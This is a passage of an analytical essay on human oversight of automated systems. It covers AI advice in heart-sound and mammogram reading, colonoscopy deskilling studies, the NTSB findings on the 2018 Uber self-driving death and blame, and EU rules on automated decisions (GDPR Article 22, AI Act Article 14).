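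Answering before seeing the advice did not help. Across both groups, the share of correct answers fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. In the last set, those who saw the advice first got 65% right, while those who answered first got 52%, about what they would have got by guessing. The initial answers of this second group did not become significantly less accurate during the session, but participants changed right answers to wrong ones after seeing the bad advice.

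All the system's advice in the last set of recordings was wrong, and on average the participants rejected more than half of it. But few of them realised that the system had become less reliable. Only six of the 48 mentioned this when the researchers asked general questions afterwards, and the number rose to 18 when they asked directly about changes in the system.

Schlicker and colleagues have a tentative explanation. Among those who answered first, confidence in their own initial answers fell sooner than trust in the system. They had been told it was 96% accurate, so they may have blamed the growing number of disagreements on their own mistakes. This is plausible, especially as nobody told them the right answers. But with only 24 people in each group, it would be rash to conclude that forming a view first does harm. The advice also deteriorated faster and more completely than real software's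 probably would, and the participants had no patient to examine, though they were also less busy than doctors in a clinic.

The study offers two standards for judging human oversight. One requires a person and an AI system together to do better than the AI alone, and the other requires them to do at least as well as the person alone. In the first set, the participants did not meet the first standard, because they got 81% right and the AI's advice was right 90% of the time. In the later sets they did better than the AI, but only because its advice had become so inaccurate, and they did worse than people working without it. A hospital that promises "human oversight" should say which standard it means.

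Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should take more responsibility for noticing failures, because they can see results for many patients at once. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers checked it against more than 38,000 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily work that out. Someone has to collect the results and be able to switch the program off, which is a job for people in command rather than for the doctor in the loop.

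### Detection after the software is switched off

Doctors may also lose a skill if they leave it to software. The best-known evidence of this deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor looks. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients when they used the software and in 36.7% when they did not.

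In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of how well doctors perform examinations without AI once they are used to having it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software in late 2021. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients they examined without it afterwards. The researchers told The Hospitalist that this "points to a genuine change in behavior".

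Other researchers were less sure. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, nearly doubled to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubted that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which could have settled part of this question. It is also unclear whether chance alone determined which patients were examined without AI.

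Differences between the patients could also have affected the result. The second period included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. That should have raised the detection rate, which makes the result look stronger. When the researchers adjusted for such factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the software arrived, compared with 27% lower in the raw figures. The doctors found about as many advanced growths and cancers as before, so it is uncertain how much the missed adenomas would have mattered to patients.

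Later studies have not confirmed the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
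|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more while they had the software, but neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse after losing it than at the start. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a small effect. The experienced doctors did not benefit from the software, which suggests they may not have relied on it much.

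Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results could both be right. The Polish doctors alternated between examinations with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Perhaps doctors look less carefully while they are used to having help, and recover once it is permanently withdrawn. But *Reply to Henry and East* describes a Japanese study in which doctors also alternated and showed no sign of deskilling, though it lasted three years, long enough for them to improve for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), another Polish study, of six doctors, found that using AI early in training improved the quality of their later work.

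The evidence for lasting deskilling is therefore thin, and Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a way to generate hypotheses. They also raise the possibility that the trials favouring AI overstated its benefit. If some doctors in those trials worked both with and without the software, using it may have made them worse at the examinations they did without it.

Their reply appeared with a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, in which van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for growths might pay more attention to inspecting the whole bowel and deciding what to do next. This is a fair point, and it would make some loss of the old skill acceptable. But the hospital then needs to know that the doctor does these other things better, and what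 will happen to patients when the software is down.

### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked beyond screening and colonoscopy in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone.

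But Wilson and colleagues noted that the combination did worse than the better of the two. The gap was 0.23 on Hedges' g, a scale that expresses differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely results vary. Statisticians would call this small. The loss was 0.27 for tasks in which people chose between set options, such as a diagnosis from a list. For tasks in which people created something, such as a text or picture, the combination did better by 0.19, although that gain could have been due to chance.

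It mattered much more who was better at the task to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse, by 0.54. One set of experiments, which used the same AI accuracy and the same design for different tasks, illustrates this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
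| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who are little better than chance at spotting fake reviews have no basis for deciding when to overrule the AI. This is only a hypothesis, but it would also explain the heart-sound results, and it supports Green's doubts about asking staff to check software that predicts better than they do. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence level, two popular remedies, made no significant difference on average.

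The results behind these averages varied widely, and most of the experiments were done in artificial conditions. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. The combination performed best in those, but there were too few results to be sure. MASAI partly used this kind of division, since the software sorted the mammograms and radiologists made the diagnosis.

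*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) responds to the meta-analysis by arguing that researchers should pay more attention to how people learn when working with AI. It also points out that people and AI reliably do well together when they judge independently and a formula combines their answers. This is another argument for letting radiologists finish reading before they see the software's result.

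### What newer models change

Since those experiments, AI has come to outperform doctors at more medical tasks. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through written diagnostic cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, and the difference was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Later models widened the gap. Medical Economics reports that o3, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since surpassed, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty specialists in internal medicine did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they reviewed. Physicians who compared Google's medical system AMIE with other physicians in 159 simulated consultations also preferred the way AMIE took a patient's history. Written cases and simulated patients leave out much of a doctor's job, such as noticing that someone is too frightened to mention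 a symptom. But the meta-analysis suggests that a doctor who makes the final decision over such a model will often make its diagnoses worse.

epocrates, a medical reference service, summarises an argument that radiology is an exception, because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there. If so, radiologists are in the position of the people classifying birds, who were good enough to know when to disagree. That may not last, and a clinic that relies on it should check it with each new version of the software.

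Doctors don't always defer to AI. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read heart scans with and without AI advice on whether a valve had become dangerously narrow. None of them consistently accepted the advice, and those who accepted more of it generally improved more. Only two improved significantly, and the group's average gain could have been due to chance. Telling these cardiologists to be more sceptical of AI would have been bad advice, because they already trusted it too little.

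### Relief from routine, or a confirming role?

Radiologists have good reason to welcome help with screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the repetitive work of reading hundreds of images a week, most of them showing no sign of cancer. The radiologists in the fatigue study that Mou and colleagues cite became less accurate within one morning. Jessie Gommers, the lead author of MASAI's final results, said in a news release quoted by AJMC that AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks, which "might shorten the waiting times for patients". If they spend the time on patients with a suspected cancer, they will use more of their training, which is what Wiener wanted for factory workers. We can't tell from the MASAI trial's figures on readings and cancers whether this happened. An employer could instead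 hire fewer radiologists and keep the rest reading at the same pace.

Much of the remaining work could also become more monotonous. If 13% of the cancers found at screening score below 10, as in the Norwegian data, and radiologists find 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, as in MASAI, then only about one in a thousand low-scoring mammograms would contain a cancer. The radiologist would spend most of her reading time confirming that the software was right. It is hard to stay alert in such a job, and a manager could easily conclude that she reads too slowly.

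Disagreeing with an AI system may also come to seem riskier than agreeing. Allan Tucker, another expert the Science Media Centre consulted, imagines a doctor who overrules the system, turns out to be wrong and has to defend the decision. A radiologist could then keep her full formal authority but gradually stop using it, as Polish clerks seem to have done, without anyone deciding that she should.

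The next step would be to let software clear the lowest-scoring mammograms alone. Sánchez describes a similar system for diabetic eye disease, which was tested on 900 people and caught 87.2% of cases with no specialist checking its results. This could be the right choice for breast screening too, if a trial as good as MASAI supported it. It would be more honest than having a radiologist glance at images that nobody expects her to question. But women and radiologists should have a say beforehand, and they won't if the human check gradually disappears without anyone noticing.

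A clinic can find out whether this is happening. Sánchez proposes recording how often clinicians disagree with the software and testing them without it, although nobody has yet shown that this makes patients safer. Van de Sande and colleagues also propose measuring performance with and without AI, and scheduling practice with the AI switched off. Schlicker and colleagues think that requiring doctors to form their own view first could help preserve their skills, although it takes some time and did not make doctors more accurate in the heart-sound experiment.

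Practising colonoscopy without AI on real patients could mean missing growths that the software would have caught. In breast screening, radiologists can avoid this risk by practising on old mammograms whose outcomes the clinic already knows. The clinic would have to count those hours as part of the job, which would use up some of the 44% it saved.

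## The Uber test-car death and who takes the blame

A radiologist whose attention wanders can look at the mammogram again, but someone watching a self-driving car may have two seconds to react. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed the woman behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down. She later pleaded guilty to a crime, and nobody else faced charges.

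The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents to prevent others and does not assign legal fault. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records.

### What the car detected

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The system did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped. The driver was on the loop, because the system kept driving unless she braked, steered, accelerated or pushed a knob.

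The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software then kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately staying still and along the next lane |
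| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if it classified her as a pedestrian and kept that classification, which it never did. Uber trained its drivers to watch for people crossing in such places but had not designed the software to account for them.

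The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. The car covered about 60 feet in that second. After the delay, it was supposed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not to make the impact less severe. It was too late to prevent the collision, so the car sounded an alert and started to slow down gently 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg. The driver grabbed the wheel almost at the moment of impact, when the car was going 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

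The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was on. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so a real car might have done worse. Uber had solved both problems by the time it resumed testing that December.

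### The driver and her employer

The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had her phone at the bottom of the centre console, streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated from video that she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, or nearly 11 minutes in all. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed that she had not.

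An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. The street lights gave enough light for the driver to see her, and nothing blocked the view.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to one person. This change in staffing let it run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019). A colleague in the passenger seat might have seen Herzberg, and would almost certainly have noticed the television show.

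Uber also had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. The company knew that drivers were using their phones, and could have guessed that occasional checks were missing some of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode and had recently received a bonus for good performance.

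Nobody at the self-driving division worked solely on safety. The head of operations was also the safety manager and had no experience managing safety. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber admitted it had underestimated how difficult the drivers' task would be.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risk, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Herzberg had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her judgement. But a car on a public road has to cope with people who make mistakes, and unlike Vasquez and Uber, Herzberg had not agreed to take part in a test.

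Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor decided there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Three years later she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

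### Was she a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that an operator who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled similarly "protects the integrity of the technological system". Elish (2016) set out the idea in a draft two years before Herzberg's death. In his newspaper column *Moral crumple zones* (Memex), John Naughton puts Vasquez in the same position as the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France jet.

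The term describes the legal outcome well. Several people at Uber decided to delay braking, switch off Volvo's system, remove the second person and leave the recordings unwatched. Herzberg might have survived if any one of those decisions had been different, but only the hourly worker in the driver's seat was convicted.

It describes Vasquez's control over the car less well. She had a clear view and a working brake pedal, and she knew that Uber banned phones. Unlike Cigna's doctors, she had the evidence in front of her and only had to look up. She was plainly at fault, as she would have been in an ordinary car.

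Blaming her also didn't protect the technology for long. Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, Uber closed its Tempe operation in May, and it sold the self-driving division in 2020. The company suffered commercially, but no executive had to answer to a court.

The argument in her favour is that people are bad at the job Uber gave her. Uber's design relied on one person to watch a car that nearly always drove well, for up to ten hours a day, and to react within seconds on the rare occasions when it didn't. The NTSB concludes from decades of research on monitoring automation for failures that "humans are very poor at this task". They also get worse at it as the system improves, because they see fewer failures. The board called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. An operator without a phone might still have been daydreaming when Herzberg stepped into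 the road.

### The MABA-MABA trap

Uber's drivers were supposed to make up for the weaknesses of unfinished software. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call the mistake behind such arrangements the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers who read that machines are good at repetition and people at handling the unexpected assume that combining them will provide both strengths. But working together changes how each performs, and handing over control creates new ways to fail.

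Some invented figures illustrate the error. Suppose the software misses one hazard in 1,000, and an alert driver misses one in ten of the hazards the software misses. Together they should miss one in 10,000. If she looks away a third of the time, they miss one in 2,500. If better software leads her to look away more, that offsets some of the improvement.

Crootof and colleagues give several examples from outside road testing. At Three Mile Island in 1979, staff uncovered the reactor core by mistake, but their instruments showed an open valve as closed, and no instrument showed whether water still covered the core. In 2017 the US destroyer John McCain collided with another ship after its captain put an unreliable new navigation system into manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering without realising it. Ten sailors died, and the Navy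 charged the captain with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the system.

They also mention 16 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot switched itself off less than a second before impact, when a person can do almost nothing. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires constant supervision. They suspect Tesla may have wanted the driver to take the blame. The timing doesn't prove this, because software that can no longer handle a situation is also likely to switch off just before a crash.

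Adding a person can still help. Michigan used software to detect fraudulent claims for unemployment benefit, and an audit found that 93% of its fully automatic accusations were wrong. When a person also reviewed the claims, 44% of the accusations were still wrong.

Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to say what a person in the loop is for. They identify nine possible roles, which can overlap. Vasquez's job involved some of them:

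| Role | What the person is there to do | Did it apply to Vasquez? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors or bias, or allow for unusual circumstances | Yes |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Yes |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | No |
| Dignitary | Spare people from having a machine alone decide about them | No |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Yes, in practice |
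| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | Yes, for Arizona |
| Friction | Slow the system down | No |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | No |
| Interface | Help other people use the system | No |

Each role has different requirements. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons must understand how the machine reached the result, but need not be able to change it. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" from Elish and Tim Hwang for a person who takes the legal and moral blame. That person may only need to be present. If a company says a person is there to correct errors but gives her only what a liability sponge needs, outsiders can reasonably suspect that it wants someone to blame.

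Vasquez's presence in the car exempted Uber from a written safety declaration. Under an order that Arizona's governor signed 17 days before the crash, companies testing cars with nobody inside had to declare in writing that the cars met certain safety conditions, but companies with a person in the car did not. The declaration would have been a weak safeguard anyway, because the state had no process for checking it.

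Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) describes a similar gap in the law. He calls systems "quasi-automation" when people do little more than rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. His examples are self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger records, and content moderation. Rules for automated decisions often do not apply once a person is involved, while rules for human decisions assume that the person was in control. A company can therefore avoid the rules for automated decisions by adding a person who lacks that control. Wagner would regulate the person and the machine together. His argument applies more clearly to a moderator with 60 seconds per post than to Vasquez, who could have stopped the car.

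### Reasons to hold the operator responsible

Many people would object that this lets a driver off too lightly. If she knows she could go to prison for watching television at the wheel, she has a strong reason not to do it, and that benefits pedestrians whatever her employer's faults. Most people would also resent being told that they can't help breaking a simple rule at work.

This argument is persuasive about the phone, because turning on a television show is a choice, and a threat can influence choices. It is less persuasive about attention, because a severe penalty cannot keep a driver alert for hours. The threat of dismissal had not kept 18 drivers off their phones, probably because they did not expect anyone to check. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts the supervisor when a driver looks away for several seconds. The cameras probably protect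 pedestrians more than a longer criminal sentence would.

Another worry is that if the operator is not answerable, nobody will be. Crootof and colleagues mention the fear that people will hand difficult decisions to algorithms to avoid responsibility for the results, and some laws require a human to be involved to prevent this. In Tempe, once the prosecutor had cleared Uber, nobody would have faced criminal consequences for Herzberg's death if the case against Vasquez had been dropped.

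Holding the driver responsible does not make the company less responsible. A court can find that Vasquez should have watched the road and also that Uber should have expected her to stop watching it. Prosecuting her was defensible, but no court examined Uber's decisions in the same way, which is a problem because an employer that expects its staff to take all the blame has less reason to improve their jobs.

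### A Florida jury divides the fault

Civil courts can divide fault, and in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami did so in a case against Tesla. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury found McGee two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

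Tesla had limited influence over how McGee, a customer, drove, whereas Uber chose its driver's hours, training and equipment, and had a camera on her. A jury that blamed Tesla for a third of McGee's crash might well have given Uber a larger share of the blame for Herzberg's death, but Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no jury considered the question.

Tesla appealed. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (Chinese news site 凤凰网, 2026) reports that on 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argue that excessive damages discourage useful innovation and that Florida law sets this limit. The limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $172 million but leave the division of fault unchanged. A Florida Senate bill to limit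 the liability of companies that make such systems stalled in March 2026, though its sponsor could reintroduce it.

The attorneys general have a point about innovation, since driver assistance may prevent more crashes than it causes. That is a reason to keep damages proportionate, but it does not justify making the driver pay all of them if the manufacturer could have cheaply prevented the misuse.

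### What should come with blame

Crootof and colleagues suggest that a person in the loop may fairly be held responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. The experience of naviHealth's coordinators suggests that she must also be able to use that power without being punished.

Vasquez nominally met most of these conditions. She could take over at once, and the NTSB did not report that Uber punished drivers for doing so. She could see the road, although she got no warning that the software kept losing track of an object ahead. She had enough time to react if she was already watching. The weak point was relying on her to be watching, because Uber measured the seconds she needed to react but paid little attention to how many hours she had to stay ready.

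An employer that wants to hold a driver responsible should give her a job that people can do for a whole shift. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and tested at no more than 25 mph. It limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two, and let any employee request a halt on safety grounds. It also removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on. If Uber had done all this in 2017 and Vasquez had still turned on a television show, she would have deserved most of the blame.

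## European law and workers managed by software

Uber also used people to check software. Between 2018 and 2020 it closed the accounts of four drivers for suspected fraud, so they could no longer get work through the app. According to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the case that followed, software called ERAF looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the decision. They had instructions to consider facts besides the software's findings. Uber told each driver that its decision was final, and three of the four messages gave no details of what the driver had supposedly done.

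The case is an example of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, assess or end people's work. The risk team worked in Krakow, Poland. WageIndicator's *March 2021* records that both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. They were in the loop by Baum and Laux's causal test, since no account closed for good without their agreement.

An Amsterdam court accepted in 2021 that people had made these decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the drivers. It held that the human reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in a summary by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, 2023).

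Uber lost on this point because it did not explain how its staff had influenced the decisions. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's complaint that Uber had not made clear how qualified or knowledgeable these employees were. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber also gave no examples or figures for drivers whom staff had contacted before deciding whether to close their accounts permanently.

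Uber replied that it had "robust processes", including meaningful human review. The staff in Krakow may have read the files carefully, but only Uber could have produced evidence of this, so the court reasonably held the lack of it against the company. ProPublica needed internal documents to find out how little time Cigna's doctors spent on claims, and a driver in London has no way of getting such figures.

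The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court thought that made it plausible that a person had really been involved. An interview does not prove that anyone listened, but it can give the reviewer facts that the software lacks, such as why a driver took a strange route, and it lets the driver object before losing an income.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

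The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the result.

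Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It applies if a bank lets software refuse mortgages by itself, but may not if the bank adds a loan officer. This gives the bank a reason to hire the cheapest officer whose involvement would avoid the rule. Wagner called this gap quasi-automation. European data protection authorities have tried to close it with guidelines. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the judgment, the guidelines require that human involvement be more than symbolic and that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision.

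The judgment also shows that people can have less right to an explanation when a human has really reviewed their case. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but the court limited this right to decisions that are solely automated. It ordered Uber to tell the three drivers which factors it had considered and roughly how much each had counted, and it rejected the company's argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. The driver whom Uber had interviewed did not get the same order, although Uber had told that driver what the alleged fraud was.

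Metikoš disagrees with the limit because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person formally makes the decision, and whoever the decision affects then has just as much interest in an explanation. The Austrian data protection authority had taken the wider view in 2020. The narrow view gives companies an odd incentive, since better human review relieves them of the duty to explain their software. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, now includes a separate right to an explanation for decisions based on many high-risk systems, which partly meets his objection.

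Although the drivers had won, an Amsterdam court found in October 2023 that Uber had still not obeyed the order to give two of them an explanation. The drivers' union, ADCU, reported the penalty in a statement titled *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

### When the score is the decision

The Uber staff checked their own employer's software. Often, though, one company calculates a score and another acts on it, so each can say the other is responsible. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

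SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the result to lenders. After a lender refused an applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. The agency described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because the agency would deny making a decision and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

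Article 22 therefore still applies to an outside agency's score when a loan officer signs whatever the score suggests. The court considered the score's effect in practice rather than the officer's signature, which makes the law harder to evade. It did not set a threshold for "strongly", though the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

How often reviewers depart from a score helps show whether they drew strongly on it. The Polish clerks appear to have done so, and the screeners in Allegheny County do not. But a low override rate is not conclusive, because careful reviewers would also seldom depart from a very accurate score. A court would have to ask, as the judges in Amsterdam did, whether the reviewers considered anything else.

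### Accounts blocked without any reviewer

In some cases, no one at Uber reviewed the software's decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions made between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently closed accounts whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, refers to "the complete absence of human intervention".

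Uber has stopped these practices and appealed against the fine. An Uber spokesperson called the fine disproportionate and said that the company's policies included human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The appeal could take years. Three earlier Dutch fines against the company are also unresolved (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

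A temporary block is easier to defend than a permanent one, because waiting even a few minutes to block an account that a stranger has taken over could put passengers in danger. But the driver can lose work in the days that follow. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of these, or roughly one in seven of all the workers surveyed, were later cleared. Texas is outside the EU and the figures are self-reported, but they suggest that a company which blocks first should review quickly and pay for the lost days if it was wrong.

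Drivers are now challenging decisions that no reviewer could realistically check. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* sets out the claims in a collective action over how Uber automatically calculates drivers' pay and allocates rides. The claimants argue that both practices breach Article 22 and that none of the exceptions applies. No court has ruled on these claims, but the 2023 judgment found that Uber's pricing affected drivers considerably, because it is a series of decisions that together determine their income.

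The drivers' complaint is about the pay formula. Having someone in Krakow approve every fare wouldn't address it, because a person who sees one fare at a time can't judge the formula. A better remedy would be to let the drivers' representatives negotiate over the formula and see its results over a year. People would then be in command of the pay system, with nobody in the loop to approve each fare.

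### Article 14, duty by duty

The GDPR gives rights to the decision subject. The AI Act of 2024 also deals with the reviewer. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring and dismissing workers, monitoring their performance, judging whether someone can repay a loan (as the bank's mortgage model does) and deciding who gets public benefits.

The article is mainly addressed to the "provider", usually the company that developed the system. It must design the system so that the people who oversee it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The earlier cases show why each is needed:

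| What the overseer must be able to do | An example of the problem |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults | Few participants in the heart-sound experiment noticed that the software was breaking down |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Radiologists often gave a wrong rating after seeing a wrong suggestion |
| Interpret the output correctly | By former employees' accounts, naviHealth's managers treated a forecast as a deadline |
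| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Polish clerks had the power to change a profile but hardly ever did |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Uber's test driver could brake, but the car alerted her only 0.2 seconds before the impact |

The fourth and fifth duties are the easiest to check, because an inspector can see whether a system has an override and a stop button. The first and third depend partly on the overseer's training. The second is the weakest, because a developer might try to meet it with a warning on the screen, and knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. Bad advice has misled even doctors with training in AI.

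When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can exempt the police and border authorities if they consider this requirement disproportionate. A second reviewer may add little if both people trust the software or both lack time. Uber required two employees on its Krakow team to agree on each account closure, and the court still found their review symbolic.

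Article 26 puts duties on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. This is more useful to the loan officer than Article 14, because her difficulties come from her employer rather than from the system's interface. She is competent and has authority on paper, but her manager weakens it by asking her to explain overrides and never approvals, and two minutes per file is hardly the support she needs. The article sets no minimum time, so a regulator or court would have to decide whether the bank had complied.

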